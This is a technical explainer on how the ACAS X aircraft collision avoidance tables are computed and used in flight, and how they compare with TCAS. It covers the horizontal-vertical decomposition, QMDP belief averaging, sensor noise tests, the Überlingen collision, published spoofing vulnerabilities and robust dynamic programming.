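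A phone can easily store a few gigabytes, but certified aircraft computers have much less memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 512 MB for the latest GE Aerospace flight management computers. These computers don't run collision avoidance, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, and Julian and colleagues wanted a version that would run on existing equipment. They used neural networks to approximate the table and considered anything under 120 MB small enough.

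Size also limits what the designers can model. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022) tests a system that tells the pilot to speed up or slow down. The grid had to register small changes in the own aircraft's speed, so the researchers gave this variable 94 values. To keep the problem manageable, they lengthened the time step from 1 second to 10. Even so, the grid they describe has about 15.6 billion combinations of values.

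### Splitting the problem in two

The recursion counts down a known time to conflict. Real aircraft turn and change speed, so no one knows in advance when, or whether, they will lose horizontal separation. One remedy is to add the horizontal motion to the state, which takes three variables: the distance between the aircraft, their relative speed, and the angle between their relative motion and the line joining them. The 2011 grid for these variables has about 730,000 states. Combining it with the 213,003 vertical states would have produced about 155 billion states and a table of more than 1 TB.

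Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, in *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, a conference paper from 2011, avoid this by solving the vertical and horizontal problems separately. The vertical variables are the controlled part, because advisories change them, and the horizontal variables are the uncontrolled part. The method rests on three assumptions:

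- The next horizontal state depends only on the present horizontal state, so an advisory to climb or descend does not affect how the aircraft turn or change speed.
- The episode ends when the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally, and the final cost depends only on the vertical state. As before, it is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise.
- Until then, the cost of each second depends only on the vertical state and the action.

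For the vertical problem, the computer treats the time to conflict as known and applies the recursion as before. This gives one table for each time from 0 to 39 seconds. Another table covers the case where the aircraft do not lose horizontal separation within that period. Its recursion starts from a final cost of 0 in every state, because there is no conflict to avoid.

The horizontal problem has its own recursion. Let Dₖ(u) be the probability that the aircraft, now in horizontal state u, will first come within 500 ft of each other in exactly k seconds. If they are already that close, D₀(u) is 1 and all the later probabilities are 0. Otherwise D₀(u) is 0, and the rest follow from

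> Dₖ(u) = sum over u′ of T(u, u′) × Dₖ₋₁(u′)

In words, the probability of a conflict in exactly ten seconds is the average, over the states the aircraft may be in one second from now, of the probability of a conflict nine seconds later. The equation has no minimum or action because the system does not control this motion. The resulting probabilities for each state are called its entry-time distribution. The remaining probability is that of no conflict within 39 seconds.

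During flight, the system looks up the entry-time distribution for the current horizontal state. For each action, it multiplies the cost in the vertical table for each entry time by the probability of that time, and adds the results. Suppose that h is −1 in the constructed example, and that there is a 50% chance of a conflict in three seconds and a 50% chance of no conflict. If there is no conflict, waiting has a cost of 0 and climbing has a cost of 0.04. The expected cost of waiting is then 0.5 × 0.060625, or about 0.030, and that of climbing is 0.5 × 0.0575 + 0.5 × 0.04, or about 0.049. The system therefore waits, although it would advise a climb if the conflict were certain.

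The vertical tables took less than two minutes to compute and 263 MB to store, and the entry-time tables took 92 seconds and 222 MB. Together they take about 500 MB, because the sizes of the two problems add instead of multiplying. However, the chosen action is only approximately optimal. Each vertical table treats the time to conflict as known, but in flight it may remain uncertain for many seconds. The combined costs therefore somewhat overestimate how well the system will be able to choose its later actions.

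To test whether the entry-time tables were worthwhile, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared them with two alternatives that need no stored distribution. One simulates 100 possible horizontal paths during flight. The other divides distance by closing speed, much as TCAS does, and treats the result as certain. Each version was tested on one million simulated encounters.

| Method | NMACs | Alerts | Reversals |
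|---|---|---|---|
| Stored entry-time distribution | 2 | 540,113 | 1,242 |
| 100 simulated paths | 11 | 400,457 | 747 |
| Distance divided by closing speed | 1 | 939,745 | 129 |
| TCAS | 101 | 994,640 | 193,582 |

The difference between one NMAC and two is too small to be meaningful, but the difference in alerts is large. Dividing distance by closing speed tends to exaggerate the risk because it does not show whether the aircraft will pass well to one side of each other. The entry-time distribution accounts for that possibility, and the system using it alerted in 54% of encounters instead of 94%. However, the simulated aircraft moved with the same random accelerations as in the model, so the results are good evidence that the decomposition works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence about real traffic, as the paper acknowledges.

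The assumption about horizontal motion is most doubtful for ACAS Xu, which can advise a turn and a climb at the same time. Its vertical tables treat horizontal motion as uncontrolled, and its horizontal tables treat vertical motion the same way.

The assumption that the episode ends at 500 ft fails when two aircraft fly nearly parallel and close slowly. They may stay within 500 ft of each other for many seconds, and an advisory during that time could still prevent a collision. The 2011 report therefore extends the calculation past the moment of conflict. Before computing the other tables, the computer applies the recursion five more times to the states with no time left, to represent five more seconds at close range. This shifts the whole alerting region towards the conflict and lets the system issue an advisory even after the aircraft have lost horizontal separation. The model's pilot also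 has a five-second delay, so this correction removes the silence described above.

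## Using the table in flight

The tables stay fixed during flight, and the system looks them up once a second. Kochenderfer and colleagues divide each one-second cycle into state estimation, which uses models of the sensors and of aircraft motion, and action selection, which uses the tables.

### From sensor reports to a belief state

In the 2011 version, each cycle starts with measurements of the intruder's distance, bearing and altitude, which Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos modelled on the TCAS sensor. The standard deviation of the error is 50 ft for distance and 10 degrees for bearing, and altitude comes in 25 ft steps. The model treats the aircraft's own altitude, vertical rate and heading as exact. Bearing is by far the weakest measurement, because at 5 nautical miles an error of 10 degrees puts the intruder about 5,300 ft to one side of its real position.

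The system uses a Kalman filter to estimate the intruder's speed and direction from successive reports, because a single set of measurements doesn't show either. Every second, the filter predicts the intruder's new position from the previous estimate and a model of how aircraft move. It then shifts this prediction part of the way towards the new measurement, with a smaller shift for a noisier sensor. The result is a Gaussian distribution, which gives a best estimate and the uncertainty around it.

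The filter applies a general rule for updating a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states the aircraft may be in. If b is the old belief, a the action taken and o the new observation, the new belief is

> b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, o) × sum over s of T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

The sum is the predicted probability of state s′ before the new report arrives. O(s′, o) is the probability of receiving that report if s′ is the true state. The ∝ means that the system scales the results to add up to 1. In the constructed example from the previous section, suppose h = 0 and h = −1 are equally likely before the report, and the report is 1.5 times as probable if h = −1 as if h = 0. The new belief is then 0.4 for h = 0 and 0.6 for h = −1.

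The system can look up only individual states, so it replaces the Gaussian with a few weighted samples. The 2011 version takes 13 samples of the horizontal position and motion, one at the best estimate and 12 around it. For the intruder's altitude and vertical rate, it uses only the best estimate, because Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected little uncertainty in these values and wanted to save computing time. The system needs to sample the advisory state only if the pilot's reaction is uncertain.

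A new sensor requires a new tracker, but the table lookup stays the same. This is an advantage over TCAS, whose logic depends on its own radio queries. Some TCAS units also track traffic using the satellite-based positions that aircraft broadcast over ADS-B, but they switch back to radio queries well before an advisory. ACAS X can use the more precise ADS-B positions for the advisory. According to Katz and colleagues, it keeps a separate track for each source, matches the tracks that belong to the same aircraft, and uses the best one.

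### Reading costs between grid points

A sample rarely falls exactly on a grid point, so the system interpolates, giving the costs at nearer points more weight. Suppose the own aircraft is level and the intruder is 130 ft above it, climbing at 100 ft/min. On the 2011 grid, 130 is 30% of the way from 100 to 200, and 100 is 40% of the way from 0 to 250. The four surrounding points receive these weights:

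| Intruder's altitude | Intruder level | Intruder climbing at 250 ft/min |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ft above | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| 200 ft above | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

If the own aircraft's vertical rate also fell between two grid values, there would be eight points. The system uses the same weights for every available action.

Interpolation works best where costs change gradually. It is least accurate at the moment of conflict, when the cost drops from 1 to 0 at a separation of 100 ft. Only the grid point at 0 ft counts as an NMAC, so interpolation gives a separation of 50 ft a cost of 0.5 instead of 1. Earlier in the encounter, the random accelerations in the model make the costs change more smoothly.

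With perfect sensors and a known time to conflict, the lookup requires only interpolation. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos used these conditions to simulate the encounter from the previous section in which TCAS advised a climb too early. When the computed logic alerted, the cost was 0.012 for a descent and 0.020 for a climb. The alert itself accounted for 0.01 of each, leaving an expected future cost of 0.002 for the descent and 0.010 for the climb. The climb's future cost was only slightly lower than the 0.013 for no advisory.

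In one million simulated head-on encounters with perfect sensors, the computed logic had 3 near mid-air collisions and TCAS had 169. The computed logic alerted in 69% of the encounters and TCAS in 99%. The simulated aircraft moved exactly as the model assumed, which favours the computed logic.

### Averaging over the belief state

When the state is uncertain, the system averages each action's cost over the belief and selects the action with the lowest average:

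> π(b) = argmin over a of [ sum over s of b(s) × J(s, a) ]

Here π(b) is the selected action, b(s) is the probability of state s, and J(s, a) is the interpolated cost from the table. This rule is called QMDP, and Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling studied it in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (1995).

A simpler rule is to find the most likely state and take the best action for it. The two rules can disagree. In the constructed example, with three seconds left and the belief calculated above, the costs are:

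| Action | h = 0 (probability 0.4) | h = −1 (probability 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.09125 | 0.060625 | 0.0729 |
| Climb | 0.100625 | 0.0575 | 0.0748 |

Waiting is better on average, even though climbing is the best action in the most likely state, h = −1. Waiting is worse than climbing by only about 0.003 if h is −1, but better by about 0.009 if h is 0. The system should therefore climb only if the probability of h = −1 is above 75%.

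Acting on the most likely state can also be too optimistic. Suppose one second is left, with a 60% chance that h is −2 and a 40% chance that it is −1. At h = −2 there is no danger, so a system that acts on the most likely state waits. But at h = −1 waiting leads to an NMAC in a quarter of cases, so the overall probability of an NMAC from waiting is 10%. The average cost is 0.10 for waiting and 0.04 for climbing, so under QMDP the system climbs.

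TCAS uses single estimates of some quantities and has extra rules for judging how reliable they are. For example, it withholds a resolution advisory if the intruder's track is highly uncertain. QMDP does not need a separate rule for this, because a less certain track spreads the weight over more states.

### When the time to conflict is uncertain

The system also averages over the time to conflict. Each of the 13 horizontal samples has its own entry-time distribution, which the system uses to weight the costs in the vertical tables before averaging the results across samples. When the bearing is uncertain, some samples may put the intruder on a collision course and others well to one side, which can make a conflict seem less likely and delay an alert.

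The calculation is small because all 13 samples share one vertical estimate, so the system can average their entry-time distributions and apply the result to the vertical tables once. With eight grid points, 41 tables and four available actions, it needs about 1,300 stored costs. ACAS X then adds any online costs and selects the action with the lowest total. The selected advisory becomes part of the state in the next cycle.

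Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also give an example with an uncertain time to conflict. Seventeen seconds into the encounter, the entry-time tables gave about a 40% probability of no conflict within 39 seconds. If a conflict did occur in that time, it would come after 12 seconds on average. Dividing distance by closing speed would have given a single time of about 22 seconds. The averaged costs were 0.00928 for a descent, 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb, so the system advised a descent.

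The intruder then began to descend faster, and the computed logic reversed its first advisory to a climb three seconds after issuing it. The aircraft were 595 ft apart vertically when they were closest horizontally. When TCAS handled the encounter, it advised a climb 13 seconds earlier than the computed logic's first alert, then reversed it, and the aircraft passed 44 ft apart vertically. The computed logic also chose the wrong direction at first, but it avoided the NMAC because it could still change its advisory in time.

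### Tests with noisy sensors

To measure the effect of sensor errors, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated each system with perfect sensors and with the noisy TCAS sensor. They tested two versions of the computed logic, one that used the stored entry-time distribution and one that divided distance by closing speed. The simulated pilots always responded as the model assumed.

In the first set of one million encounters, the aircraft approached roughly head-on and accelerated at random. The second set came from an encounter model, a statistical model that generates realistic close encounters. Researchers had fitted it to nine months of radar data. The cost of an alert was 0.001 in the first set and 0.01 in the second. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for perfect sensors and the second is for noisy ones.

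| Measure | Stored entry-time distribution | Distance divided by closing speed | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per million, random accelerations | 1 → 29 | 1 → 8 | 61 → 75 |
| Alerts, random accelerations | 72% → 75% | 99% → 90% | 99% → 99% |
| NMACs per million, radar-based | 61 → 70 | 37 → 34 | 154 → 143 |
| Alerts, radar-based | 12% → 20% | 40% → 39% | 47% → 50% |

In the radar-based encounters with noisy sensors, the version with the stored distribution had half as many NMACs as TCAS and alerted less than half as often. But noise made it alert much more often than it did with perfect sensors. It also had to strengthen its advisory in 11% of encounters, up from 5%, while TCAS did so in about 1%. The small decreases in NMACs for the other two systems could be due to chance.

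The cruder version had fewer near mid-air collisions than the stored distribution when the sensors were noisy. It is less sensitive to bearing errors because it does not use the bearing to estimate the time to conflict. In the radar-based encounters, however, it alerted about twice as often as the stored distribution.

The researchers tested sensitivity to bearing error by varying its standard deviation from 0 to 15 degrees, with 500,000 simulations for each setting. TCAS's performance hardly changed, since it uses the bearing only to suppress alerts when the intruder should pass well to one side. The version with the stored distribution was the most sensitive, especially in the head-on encounters, where a large error could make a dangerous intruder appear to be heading elsewhere. In the radar-based encounters, that version's performance did not degrade significantly, and it still had fewer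 NMACs and alerts than TCAS.

The tests favoured the computed logic in several ways. In the main comparison, the simulated errors matched the ones the tracker assumed and had no lasting bias. Katz and colleagues note that real bearing errors are correlated over time, which makes them harder for a tracker to average out. The researchers also set the tracker to expect horizontal accelerations of 8 ft/s² in the first set of encounters and 30 ft/s² in the second, but in flight there is no way to know which kind of encounter is under way. The tests did not include a version of the same logic that acted on only the most likely state, so they do not show how much of the improvement over TCAS came from averaging over possible states.

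### Actions that gather information

QMDP accounts for uncertainty about the present state but assumes that this uncertainty will disappear after the next step, because J(s, a) in the table is the cost of taking action a in a known state s and then acting optimally in states that are also known. As a result, the system never selects an action to reduce that uncertainty.

Suppose the constructed example had a fourth action that was the same as waiting but also switched on a perfect sensor, at a cost of 0.001. This action would cost 0.001 more than waiting in every state, so its average cost would be higher for any belief and the system would never choose it, even though the information could be valuable. With one second left and an even chance that h is +1 or −1, the best choice is to wait, at an expected cost of 0.25. If h were known, the system could give the right advisory at a cost of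 0.04.

Taking future uncertainty into account requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the system receives only imperfect observations of the state. A POMDP policy must give an action for every possible belief, and computing an exactly optimal one is usually infeasible. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos accepted QMDP because the choice of advisory has little effect on what the system learns. The sensor reports the intruder's distance, bearing and altitude every second, regardless of whether the own aircraft climbs, descends or stays level.

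The assumption still matters if the sensor is poor. The cost of 0.0729 for waiting in the earlier example is too low if the system will remain unsure of h a second later. For sensors that give relatively poor estimates, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos recommend lowering the cost of an alert to maintain safety. Engineers would have to compute a new table with the lower cost, so the tables are not completely independent of the sensors.

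QMDP is less suitable when the aircraft has to manoeuvre to see the intruder. In *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs*, Bai, Hsu and colleagues modelled an unmanned aircraft with a camera that covers 110 degrees to each side but only 15 degrees above and below. Computing an approximate POMDP policy that takes future observations into account took up to eight hours on an eight-core server. Under this policy, when the camera detects nothing, the aircraft turns right for two six-second steps to scan more of the sky. If the camera still detects nothing, the aircraft stops turning, because further searching is unlikely to be worthwhile. The aircraft may also climb and then descend to locate an intruder more precisely.

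In 15,000 simulated encounters, this policy had a risk ratio of 0.0007, compared with 0.035 for an earlier POMDP policy that could only climb or descend. The new policy could also turn and did not rely on a coarse grid, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of searching. Manoeuvring also carried a penalty of only 0.1 per step, compared with 10,000 for an NMAC. When Bai and colleagues raised the manoeuvring penalty to 2, the risk ratio rose to 0.097.

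In some other applications, the main purpose of an action is to gather information. Cassandra's *A Survey of POMDP Applications* describes machine maintenance, where taking a machine apart reveals the condition of its components but stops production. An operator following QMDP would never stop production just to inspect the machine, because QMDP assumes that the machine's condition will be known after the next step anyway. The same problem would arise with inspections of bridges and aircraft parts, where an undetected fault can kill people.

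## What the model leaves out, and what that costs

The costs in a logic table are correct only for the aircraft, pilots and sensors that the model describes. Some differences between the model and real flight are deliberate, because a fuller model would be too large to solve. Others come from rounding to a grid, costs that leave out something pilots care about, or false data.

### Variables dropped to save space

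The published grids have no variable for height above the ground, so the table gives the same advice at 800 ft as at 36,000 ft. If an intruder is slightly above, that advice may be to descend at 1,500 ft/min. From 800 ft, an aircraft would hit the ground in 32 seconds at that rate, or in 19 seconds at the strengthened rate of 2,500 ft/min. The table includes no penalty for hitting the ground, because an NMAC is the only disaster in the model.

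The table also contains very little information about how long an advisory has been displayed. In the 2011 model, the advisory state counts down the seconds until the pilot responds and then stays at 0. A climb advisory that appeared 6 seconds ago is therefore in the same state as one that appeared 30 seconds ago, and reversing either has the same cost. But crews find a reversal much more confusing when they have just started to climb. The designers later used online costs to address both omissions.

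### Simplified aircraft and pilots

The model treats an intruder's vertical accelerations as random, independent of each other and zero on average, but real pilots fly to a plan. An airliner climbing at 1,500 ft/min towards an altitude assigned by a controller will almost certainly level off there. The 2011 model, with its noise of 3 ft/s², gives a probability of only about 0.4% that the aircraft will have stopped climbing ten seconds from now. The system may therefore alert the crew to an intruder that was about to level off safely below them.

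The model's intruder also never reacts to the own aircraft. A real pilot who sees a collision coming may manoeuvre to avoid it, possibly in the same direction as the own aircraft.

In the basic model, by contrast, the own aircraft's pilot always starts the advised manoeuvre on schedule. The Boston radar data showed that many pilots do not, and that some move the opposite way.

### The Überlingen collision

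On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS and had been cruising at 36,000 ft. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) and the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* both reconstruct the last minute before the collision.

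| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
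| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the crew kept following the controller. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but more slowly than its logic assumed. They took about 14 seconds after the advisory to reach 1,500 ft/min. With the assumed five-second delay and quarter-g acceleration, they would have taken about 8 seconds.

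Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated the encounter and found, according to BFU, that the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately. Eurocontrol also tested a change to TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. With this change, TCAS would have reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had complied. The installed version could reverse an advisory only if several conditions were met, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 ft apart in the new direction. With both aircraft descending, the conditions were never met.

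Katz and colleagues present the accident as an example of what can happen when behaviour differs from TCAS's assumptions. The investigators placed more weight on people and organisations, naming the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes, and contradictory rules and poor staffing among the underlying ones.

A table computed from the basic 2011 model would have had a similar weakness. Five seconds after a climb advisory, the model predicts that the pilot is starting to climb. If the pilot descends instead, the system measures the new vertical rate a second later, but the model still uses the advisory state to predict a climb from that moment on. The stored cost of continuing the advisory therefore stays too low. The system could still reverse the advisory once the measured positions favoured a descent, but perhaps too late.

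Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos also built models with less predictable pilots, but even those did not explicitly include a pilot who moves against the advisory.

### Other aircraft and controllers

The model also leaves out anyone who can give the aircraft instructions, such as the controller at Überlingen. It includes only two aircraft, and a second intruder would add at least two variables, its relative altitude and its vertical rate. With 21 values each, as in the 2011 grid, these would make the table 441 times larger, increasing it from 263 MB to about 116 GB.

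The omission matters when the own aircraft is flying level between two intruders, one above and one below. If the system consults the table only for the closer intruder, and that one is above, it may advise a descent towards the other. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found this fault when they tested the simplest way of handling two intruders, avoiding whichever was closer. The system would later reverse the advisory, but starting with a climb or a short wait would have been better.

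### Errors from the grid

Even if the model described the aircraft perfectly, dividing it into a grid would introduce errors. If an intruder climbs at a steady 750 ft/min while the own aircraft stays level, it gains 12.5 ft every second, or 100 ft in eight seconds. On the 2011 grid, however, relative altitude can only be a multiple of 100 ft. Leaving random accelerations aside, the modeled intruder therefore has a 12.5% chance each second of jumping up by 100 ft and an 87.5% chance of staying where it is.

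After eight seconds, the average gain is 100 ft, as it should be, but the calculation gives a 34% chance that the intruder has gained no altitude and a 26% chance that it has gained at least 200 ft. The intruder's climb is steady, so this spread comes from the calculation. A finer grid would reduce it but enlarge the table.

The five acceleration samples introduce an error in the other direction. In these samples, each aircraft has a one-in-three chance of accelerating up or down at 3 ft/s², and otherwise doesn't accelerate. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 ft/s² instead of the intended 3. The table therefore includes too little randomness from the samples and too much from the grid, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel in every state.

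### Costs that miss what pilots want

Dynamic programming finds the best policy for the costs it is given, so a better prediction of the aircraft's motion cannot correct a missing cost. In the 2011 model, an alert has the same cost whether the intruder is 100 ft or 900 ft above. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos noted that discouraging advisories might be desirable when two aircraft are flying level and more than 500 ft apart. A crew in that position could reasonably consider an alert needless, which the 2013 costs reflect but the 2011 costs do not.

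The designers of the cost function may not notice such an omission until pilots or simulations reveal an advisory that is unacceptable in a cockpit even though it is optimal under the model.

### Faulty and forged data

The system can also give the wrong advice because it looks up the wrong state in the table. It gets an intruder's altitude from the intruder's own altimeter, through its transponder. If the intruder is 50 ft below the system's own aircraft but its altimeter reads 150 ft too high, it will appear to be 100 ft above, and the system may advise a descent towards it. Averaging over a belief state protects against errors that the sensor model includes, but the 2011 sensor model doesn't include lasting bias. Repeated reports with the same error would therefore make the tracker assign more probability to the wrong altitude.

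Someone can also send false data on purpose. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory released on 21 January 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025), describes two flaws in TCAS II, the version of TCAS in current use. The first, which has no mitigation, is that false radio signals can make non-existent aircraft appear on the display and may trigger unwanted resolution advisories. The second could allow an attacker to disable resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders, and is fixed by a newer transponder or an upgrade to ACAS X. CISA judged both flaws unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory and had received no reports of attacks.

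Replacing rules with a table does not solve the problem of false aircraft. The belief state covers uncertainty about where an intruder is, but not about whether it exists. ACAS X has some protection because it must check a position broadcast over ADS-B against a reply to its own radio query before using it, but neither the broadcast nor the reply proves who sent it.

Two of the researchers who reported the TCAS flaws had already studied the newer system, ACAS X. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues ran the standard ACAS X code on 6,000 recorded flight paths from around six airports in *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). False traffic triggered an alert in 44% of the simulations, and in 79% when the aircraft was at low altitude. Aircraft deviated from their original paths by an average of 590 ft. The researchers also found that an attacker would have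 little fine control over where the aircraft went.

After Überlingen, regulators required pilots to follow resolution advisories. This brings pilots' behaviour closer to what the model assumes, but also makes them more likely to follow a false advisory. Repeated false alarms could make pilots less likely to follow advisories. Smith and colleagues cite a flight simulator study in which crews who thought TCAS was malfunctioning tended to turn off its resolution advisories or put the system on standby.

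### Flying a table in the wrong conditions

In 2011, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos measured how much a wrong model degrades performance by computing a table for one set of conditions and testing it in others. They used the two-dimensional version of the table, and the system estimated the time to conflict by dividing distance by closing speed. In the main set of simulations, the aircraft approached each other almost head-on from about 40 seconds away. Without any acceleration or advisory, every encounter would have ended in an NMAC.

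The researchers computed the table for random vertical accelerations with a standard deviation of 8 ft/s², which is about a quarter of g and as strong as the expected response to a first advisory. They then varied the noise in the simulated encounters from 0 to 15 ft/s², with one million simulations at each setting.

With no noise, both the computed logic and TCAS alerted in every encounter and prevented every NMAC. As the noise increased, some aircraft drifted apart without help, so both systems at first alerted less often. Others became harder to predict, so NMACs became more common. The computed logic had its lowest alert rate at 8 ft/s², where the noise matched its model. It performed worse at higher noise levels, but still did significantly better than TCAS throughout the range.

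The next experiment kept the noise in the encounters at 8 ft/s² and varied the noise in the model used to compute the table. Tables computed for more noise were more cautious, but most of the safety benefit came from raising the model's noise to the level in the encounters. Engineers who are unsure of the right value can therefore decide which way to err knowing that underestimating how erratically aircraft fly leads to more NMACs, while overestimating it mainly leads to more alerts.

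Both experiments changed only one number, and the aircraft still moved with the kind of random acceleration that the table assumed. For a harder test, the researchers used the radar-based encounter model, which has a different structure. It represents links between variables such as airspace, aircraft type and speed, and it lets turn rates and vertical rates change more realistically over time.

In one million of these encounters, the best version of the computed logic with an alert cost of 0.01 had an NMAC rate of 0.0875%, compared with 1.13% for TCAS. Both alerted in about 93% of encounters. Tables computed for several noise levels at once reduced the NMAC rate further.

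The 0.0875% rate is the lowest among tables computed for different noise levels. The researchers found the best table by testing all of them on the radar-based encounters. Engineers choosing a table before such a test could easily pick a worse one.

### Finding weak spots state by state

An average over a million encounters can hide a small group of states in which the system performs badly. To find such states, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos kept the policy fixed and calculated its probability of an NMAC from every grid state under another transition model. In its simplest form, the calculation is

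> Mₖ(s) = sum over s′ of T′(s, π(s), s′) × Mₖ₋₁(s′)

Here π(s) is the action that the existing policy selects, and T′ gives the transition probabilities in the test model. Mₖ(s) is the probability that an encounter in state s with k seconds left will end in an NMAC. M₀(s) is 1 if s is an NMAC and 0 otherwise. The equation resembles the one used to compute the table, but it has no minimum over actions because the policy is already fixed. The same approach can estimate how often the system will alert by counting alerts instead of NMACs.

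In the constructed example from the section on dynamic programming, the offline model assumes that the intruder's relative altitude, h, changes at random by at most one step per second. Suppose real intruders sometimes move two steps. In the test model, random changes of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2 have probabilities of 5%, 20%, 50%, 20% and 5%. The policy stays the same, with a climb whenever climbing and descending are equally good. The table shows the probability of an NMAC under each model.

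| h | 1 second left, offline model | 1 second left, test model | 2 seconds left, offline model | 2 seconds left, test model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| ±1 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 25% | 20% | 6.25% | 7.75% |

With one second left, the probability of an NMAC from h = 0 is lower under the test model than under the offline model. The policy is weak at h = ±2, where it waits because the offline model rules out a two-step move. Under the test model, waiting there carries a 5% risk of an NMAC, which has a cost of 1, so the expected cost of that risk is 0.05. An alert would remove the risk at a cost of 0.04, so a table computed from the test model would alert.

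For the 8.7 million states of the 2011 grid, the calculation took eight seconds on one processor. Simulating encounters from each state would have taken about 17 years even at one minute per state, a tenth of the time the researchers' usual runs of a million encounters took. Because the calculation is so fast, engineers can try many transition models and see where each one causes trouble.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos mapped the results for noise levels of 0, 8 and 15 ft/s². As the noise increased, the dangerous region spread and its edges blurred. They found no isolated pockets of high risk and took the gradual changes as evidence that the logic was robust across the grid.

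The method can test only errors that can be expressed in the grid's variables. It cannot find problems involving low altitude or a third aircraft, because the states contain neither. The radar-based encounter model has too many variables for the grid, with 16 for the start of an encounter alone. The calculation also includes the grid's rounding errors, and it does not show how often aircraft enter a weak state.

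### How far the results reach

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos concluded that the computed logic can still perform significantly better than TCAS when its model is inaccurate. Their results support this for the errors they tested, but a system that performs better than TCAS may still not be safe enough for a particular use.

The size of the computed logic's advantage over TCAS also depends on the encounters tested. In the radar-based test above, TCAS had about 13 times as many NMACs as the computed logic. In the later sensor tests, which also used the radar-based model, TCAS had only about four times as many as a similar version of the logic when both had perfect sensors. TCAS's NMAC rate was more than 70 times lower in the later tests, and it alerted in 47% of encounters instead of 93%. This suggests far fewer of the aircraft in the later tests were on a collision course.

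The models used for testing also simplify reality. Recorded traffic contains very few near mid-air collisions, partly because TCAS prevents them, so there is little real evidence about how aircraft behave in the last seconds before one. The radar-based encounters are more realistic than random accelerations, but they still depend on what their designers chose to represent.

Most importantly, the researchers could test only the errors they had thought of. In the 2011 experiments on wrong models, the aircraft moved in unexpected ways, but the sensors were perfect, there was only one intruder and the pilots responded on schedule. Neither the model nor the tests included a crew following a controller's instruction that contradicted the collision avoidance system, as happened at Überlingen.

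*A Systematic Performance Evaluation of TCAS II and ACAS Xa* (van Beek, 2021), a later study at Delft University of Technology from outside the development team, varied some of these other assumptions. It simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried the same system, with 10,000 runs for each uncertain case. ACAS Xa generally had fewer NMACs than TCAS. Both systems were most sensitive to the probability that pilots respond to the first advisory, the average delay before they act, and altimeter bias. For ACAS Xa the effect was nearly proportional, so doubling the average delay, for example, roughly doubled the probability of an NMAC. TCAS was generally less sensitive to these factors.

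ACAS Xa started from a lower NMAC rate, so it could remain safer even after its rate had doubled. But its advantage shrinks as pilots and altimeters depart further from the assumptions. When van Beek worsened all the pilot-delay settings together in her simulations, there were fewer NMACs than when she worsened some of them separately. She could not explain this without further analysis.

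## Widening the offline model: worst-case optimisation and uncertain pilots

Engineers can address some model gaps before they compute the table. If they do not know how erratically intruders fly, they can list several candidate models and compute a table that guards against the worst case among them. If they know roughly how often something happens, such as a pilot responding late, they can include those probabilities in a single, more detailed model.

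### Guarding against several models at once

Robust dynamic programming changes one step of the ordinary recursion. For each action, the computer calculates the expected cost under every candidate model and keeps the highest. It then selects the action for which this worst-case cost is lowest:

> Jₖ(s) = min over a of max over i of [ C(s, a) + sum over s′ of Tᵢ(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Tᵢ is the i-th transition model on the list, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The table stores one worst-case cost per action, so it is no larger than an ordinary table.

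In the constructed example from the section on dynamic programming, the intruder's relative altitude, h, changes at random by −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose the engineers add a more erratic model, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. With one second left and h = 0, the expected costs are:

| Action | Calm model | Erratic model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
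| Climb | 0.29 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The robust table advises a climb, at a cost of 0.415 instead of the original 0.29. Waiting is worse if the intruder is calm, because it will probably stay level with the own aircraft, while climbing is worse if the intruder is erratic, because it is more likely to climb too. An ordinary table computed for the most erratic model would therefore not have the same effect, since it would advise waiting with one second left.

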